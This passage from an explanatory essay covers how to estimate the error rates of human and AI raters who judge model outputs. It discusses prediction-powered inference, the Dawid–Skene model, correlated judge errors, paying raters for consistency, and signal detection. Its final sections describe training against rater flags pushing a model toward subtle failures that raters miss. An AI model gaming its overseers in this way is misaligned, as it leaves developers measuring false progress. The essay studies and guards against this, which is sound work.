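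The test is worth running only if it detects good models more often than a test that ignores the judge and uses only the trusted verdicts. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which it does, and the example above fails that condition. If experts check 200 randomly chosen outputs, the share they find bad has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the developer instead uses the experts' verdicts only to estimate the TPR and FPR, and then uses those estimates to correct the raters' 12%, the standard error is 2.3 points.

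A method called prediction-powered inference uses both sources:

estimate = bad share in the expert sample + λ · (flagged share overall − flagged share in the expert sample).

If experts find 9% of their sample bad and raters flagged 11% of it, compared with 12% overall, the sample was probably a little better than average. The best λ here is about 0.6, which raises the estimate to 9.6% and lowers the standard error to 1.5 points. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, this approach usually passed more of the good models than their own test. They prefer theirs because it gives the TPR and FPR, which help a developer choose between judges.

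The combined method requires experts to check a random sample of the current outputs. If the trusted items come from elsewhere, such as planted mistakes, the developer has to use the correction formula and assume that raters catch planted mistakes as often as real ones.

### The Dawid–Skene model

When there aren't enough trusted answers, a developer can have several raters judge the same items and infer their error rates from the pattern of agreement. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979. Bonald and Combes (2016) write in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* that such problems first arose in medicine, where several clinicians assessed the same patients.

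In the Dawid–Skene model, every item has a hidden true answer, and a share π_t of items have the true answer t. Each rater j has a table of probabilities C_j(t, k) of answering k when the truth is t. With two possible answers, the table contains just the rater's TPR and FPR and their complements. Given the true answer, raters make their mistakes independently, so the probability of a set of answers to one item is

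Σ_t π_t · Π_j C_j(t, answer of rater j).

The developer knows neither the raters' tables nor the true answers, and needs each to estimate the other. The usual method starts by guessing the true answers, for example by majority vote on each item. It then alternates between estimating each rater's table from the current guesses and using the tables to calculate a new probability for each possible true answer.

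Suppose the current tables give three raters accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and that both answers are equally common. The best rater chooses A and the other two choose B. The odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96,

so A has a probability of 49%. When the fit next updates the tables, this item counts as 0.49 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.51 for each of the others. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before, but the fit can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

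### Three raters without known answers

If each rater's error rate doesn't depend on which answer is correct, a developer can find the accuracies of three raters without iteration. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) does this by counting how often each pair disagrees, and Bonald and Combes extend the idea to larger groups.

Let a₁ be the first rater's accuracy, and define skill as s₁ = 2a₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so raters 1 and 2 agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives their agreement score,

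c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = s₁s₂.

Multiplying the first rater's two scores gives c₁₂c₁₃ = s₁²s₂s₃, and dividing by c₂₃ = s₂s₃ leaves

s₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

For raters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4:

| Pair | Items on which they agree | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so the first rater's skill is 0.8 and their accuracy is 90%. The same method gives the other two accuracies.

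Three raters who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would produce the same table. The developer therefore has to assume that, on average, raters are right more than half the time. Bonald and Combes also require at least three raters whose accuracy differs from chance.

The method needs many more items than direct checking. With 1,000 shared items, the first rater's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and direct checking would achieve the same with about 145 trusted items. The estimate is much less precise when raters are weaker, because the formula then divides by a score close to zero. Bonald and Combes prove that, for any method, the number of items needed for a given precision grows with the inverse fourth power of skill, so halving everyone's skill requires about 16 times as many items. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same three-way formula to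 combine automatic labelling rules, and its error bound also rises steeply as the least accurate rule approaches chance.

### Mistakes that raters share

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose raters 1 and 2 share a false belief that makes both wrong on 20% of items, and each is right on 90% of the rest. Rater 3 doesn't share the belief and is right on 80% of both kinds of item. The agreement scores are then 0.712 for raters 1 and 2, and 0.264 for each of the other pairs.

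| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% |
| 2 | 72% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 66% |

The two misled raters agree with each other so often that both look excellent, and the most accurate rater looks the worst. A developer who weighted votes by estimated skill would give raters 1 and 2 even more influence.

Testing whether raters' errors are independent takes at least four raters, because with three, estimating their skills uses all the data. If the errors are independent, c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ all equal the product of the four skills. Here, adding a fourth rater with independent errors would make c₁₂c₃₄ nearly four times as large as the other two products, which would show that the original raters' errors are not independent.

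But this check fails if everyone holds the false belief. Suppose all four raters independently give the right answer 90% of the time on ordinary items, and the wrong answer 90% of the time on the 20% of items that the belief affects. Their agreement scores are the same as those of raters who are right 90% of the time on every item, but their true accuracy is 74%.

AI judges show how much shared errors can matter. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the Dawid–Skene model to its nine judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The Dawid–Skene model got 70.7% of items right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. On a different reasoning test, the Dawid–Skene model did slightly better than the majority vote, getting 89.5%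 right compared with 88.7%.

By this measure, ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent ones, while the nine AI judges' labels carried only as much as about two. However, the test treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so it could not detect a mistake that most people make.

Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading AI models from different companies, each right 91–93% of the time on pairs of responses with known answers. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure how strongly judges' errors are correlated and to choose a voting rule before applying it to new data.

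When people and AI systems label data together, they may give the same answer because it is right or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) updates the probability of each explanation as new judgements arrive, so it does not treat every agreement as evidence of accuracy.

### Reliability estimates for preference labels

Preferences are harder for the Dawid–Skene model to handle because it counts honest minority votes as mistakes. It also sorts quality into a few classes, although quality varies by degree. *AGORA* (2026) analyses AI judges' ratings and finds that, when true quality is continuous, the model's error stays above a certain level however many items are rated.

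*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published in July 2026, nonetheless uses the model to clean preference data. It allows three true answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and scores each rater by their probability of answering correctly, averaged over the three cases. Someone who answered at random would score 0.33. The 227 raters in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, scored 0.65 on average, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the few who scored below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

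The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label listed for every item as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. The six resulting scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Each score describes a position in the list, which may combine the work of many people.

The paper suggests that the scores do not unfairly penalise raters who receive ambiguous comparisons. That seems doubtful, since the model gives each rater a single table for all items and has no measure of item difficulty. Randomly assigning items to raters would be a more dependable safeguard.

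The fitted model classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when all raters were weighted equally. The researchers removed ties before training and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. On a test of difficult requests, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% for a Qwen model. Most other comparisons in the paper favoured the new method.

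When the researchers kept the weighting but dropped the reliability estimates, the Llama model's win rate was 42.5%, so the estimates seem to help. But part of the benefit may come from removing disputed comparisons, which a developer could do without estimating anyone's reliability. The paper has no trusted answers to check the scores against.

### Monitoring and paying raters

In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues ask how an employer can tell whether a rater is paying attention. In their model, a rater judges a share g of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest.

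Comparing a rater's labels with an expert's reveals very little when the comparisons are close calls. If careful people split 60–40, a careful rater agrees with a careful expert 52% of the time, and someone labelling at random agrees 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues used preference models to estimate how close the calls were in four public datasets. In three of them, an employer would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to distinguish a fully attentive rater from a somewhat less attentive one, even with an ideal test. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the employer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

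Liu and colleagues propose giving raters some comparisons twice instead. They write the chance of matching answers as

½ + g(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. This doesn't depend on whether other people share the rater's taste, so it works equally well on close calls.

The formula leaves out lapses of attention on the second occasion. If lapses are independent, the rater is careful both times with probability g², so g² should replace g. A rater who is careful 80% of the time and never changes their mind would then give matching answers 82% of the time, rather than the 90% implied by the formula. An employer who saw 82% and used the published formula would conclude that the rater was careful only 64% of the time.

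The paper then compares two ways of paying for consistency: a fixed bonus for passing a test, and pay proportional to the share of matching answers. Both fall short of what an employer could achieve by observing attention directly. With n checks, the shortfall under proportional pay shrinks as 1/n, and no other scheme can improve on that rate. With the bonus, it shrinks more slowly, as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay and to a little less than half with the bonus.

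These results assume that raters dislike risk, understand the contract and choose the level of attention that suits them best. The supporting evidence comes from simulations, not from raters working under the two contracts. The model also omits the possibility that a rater earns the money by always picking the longer response, which is perfectly consistent and requires no reading. Swapping the order on the second showing would catch raters who always click on the left, but not those who always pick the longer response. An employer who pays for consistency should therefore also include trusted items on which the longer response is clearly worse.

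### Separating sensitivity from bias

Two raters can have different TPRs because one is better at spotting problems or because one is quicker to flag anything doubtful. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each output produces some level of suspicion in the rater, that the levels for good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the rater flags anything above a personal threshold. The distance between the curves measures sensitivity:

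d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR),

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The position of the threshold measures bias, and is −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] relative to the midpoint between the curves.

A TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5% give a sensitivity of 2.5. Suppose the TPR later falls to 50%. If the FPR has fallen to 0.6%, sensitivity is still 2.5 and the raters have only become more reluctant to flag, which clearer instructions might fix. If the FPR is still 5%, sensitivity has dropped to 1.6. The raters have become worse at telling bad outputs from good ones, so they need more time, better information or different training.

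### Why the estimates expire

Error rates depend on the outputs as well as the raters, so they can change when the model does, even if the raters do not. Suppose two thirds of a model's failures are obvious and raters catch 95% of them, while the rest are subtle and raters catch half. The TPR is 80%. Training that penalises flagged outputs removes the obvious failures fastest. Once only subtle ones remain, the TPR is 50%, although the raters are as good at spotting each kind as before.

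With a TPR of 0.5, the earlier flag rate of 12% implies a true failure rate of 0.07/0.45, or about 15.6%, instead of 9.3%. A developer who kept using the old TPR could also infer progress that had not happened. If the model failed 15.6% of the time before training, when the TPR was still 0.8, raters would have flagged 16.7% of its outputs. If training only replaced obvious failures with subtle ones, the flag rate would drop to 12%, and the developer would calculate that failures had fallen from 15.6% to 9.3%.

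Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large error of this kind when comparing two models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. An AI judge, Mistral Large, marked their answers to biology questions. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

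Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference, with trusted answers for each model, put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points. Fiedler concludes that a developer with such a poor judge should weaken the claim rather than look for a more favourable estimator. The study compared two different models, not one model before and after training, but training can change outputs in similar ways. Debate has the same problem when debaters steer towards questions that people get wrong.

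### A data-collection design

A developer can plan for these problems when collecting the labels. In each round of training, experts would check a random sample of the current model's outputs without seeing the raters' verdicts, because people tend to favour a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict and may have influenced the trusted labels. The developer should also keep the checked outputs out of training, so that the model cannot learn them.

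Experts should spend most of their time on outputs that nobody flagged, because those contain the failures that raters miss. In the original example, about 2% of unflagged outputs are bad, so experts would have to check 1,000 to find about 21 missed failures. They can check flagged outputs at a different rate, as long as the developer records both sampling rates and weights the results accordingly.

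At least four raters should judge some of the same items, in groups that change from item to item. Assigning raters at random keeps difficult items from making one person look careless, and having a fourth rater makes it possible to test for shared errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by combining strong and weak AI judges than by using strong ones alone. Recruiting people with different backgrounds and expertise might have a similar effect, but this would need to be checked using the trusted items.

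Raters should see some comparisons again later, with the responses in the opposite order. The developer should log a stable pseudonym for each rater, the time of each label, the order of the responses, and the model and instruction versions. Without these records, nobody can later distinguish a tired rater from a careless one, or a change in the instructions from a change in the model.

After each round, the developer would estimate the TPR and FPR again on new outputs, and also ask the raters to judge trusted items from earlier rounds that they have not seen. If the TPR falls only on the new outputs, the model's failures have become harder to spot. If it also falls on the earlier items, the raters or their working conditions have probably changed. Long training runs need these checks at intervals, because a developer who waits until the end may find that the model has spent most of the run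 learning to produce failures that raters do not notice.
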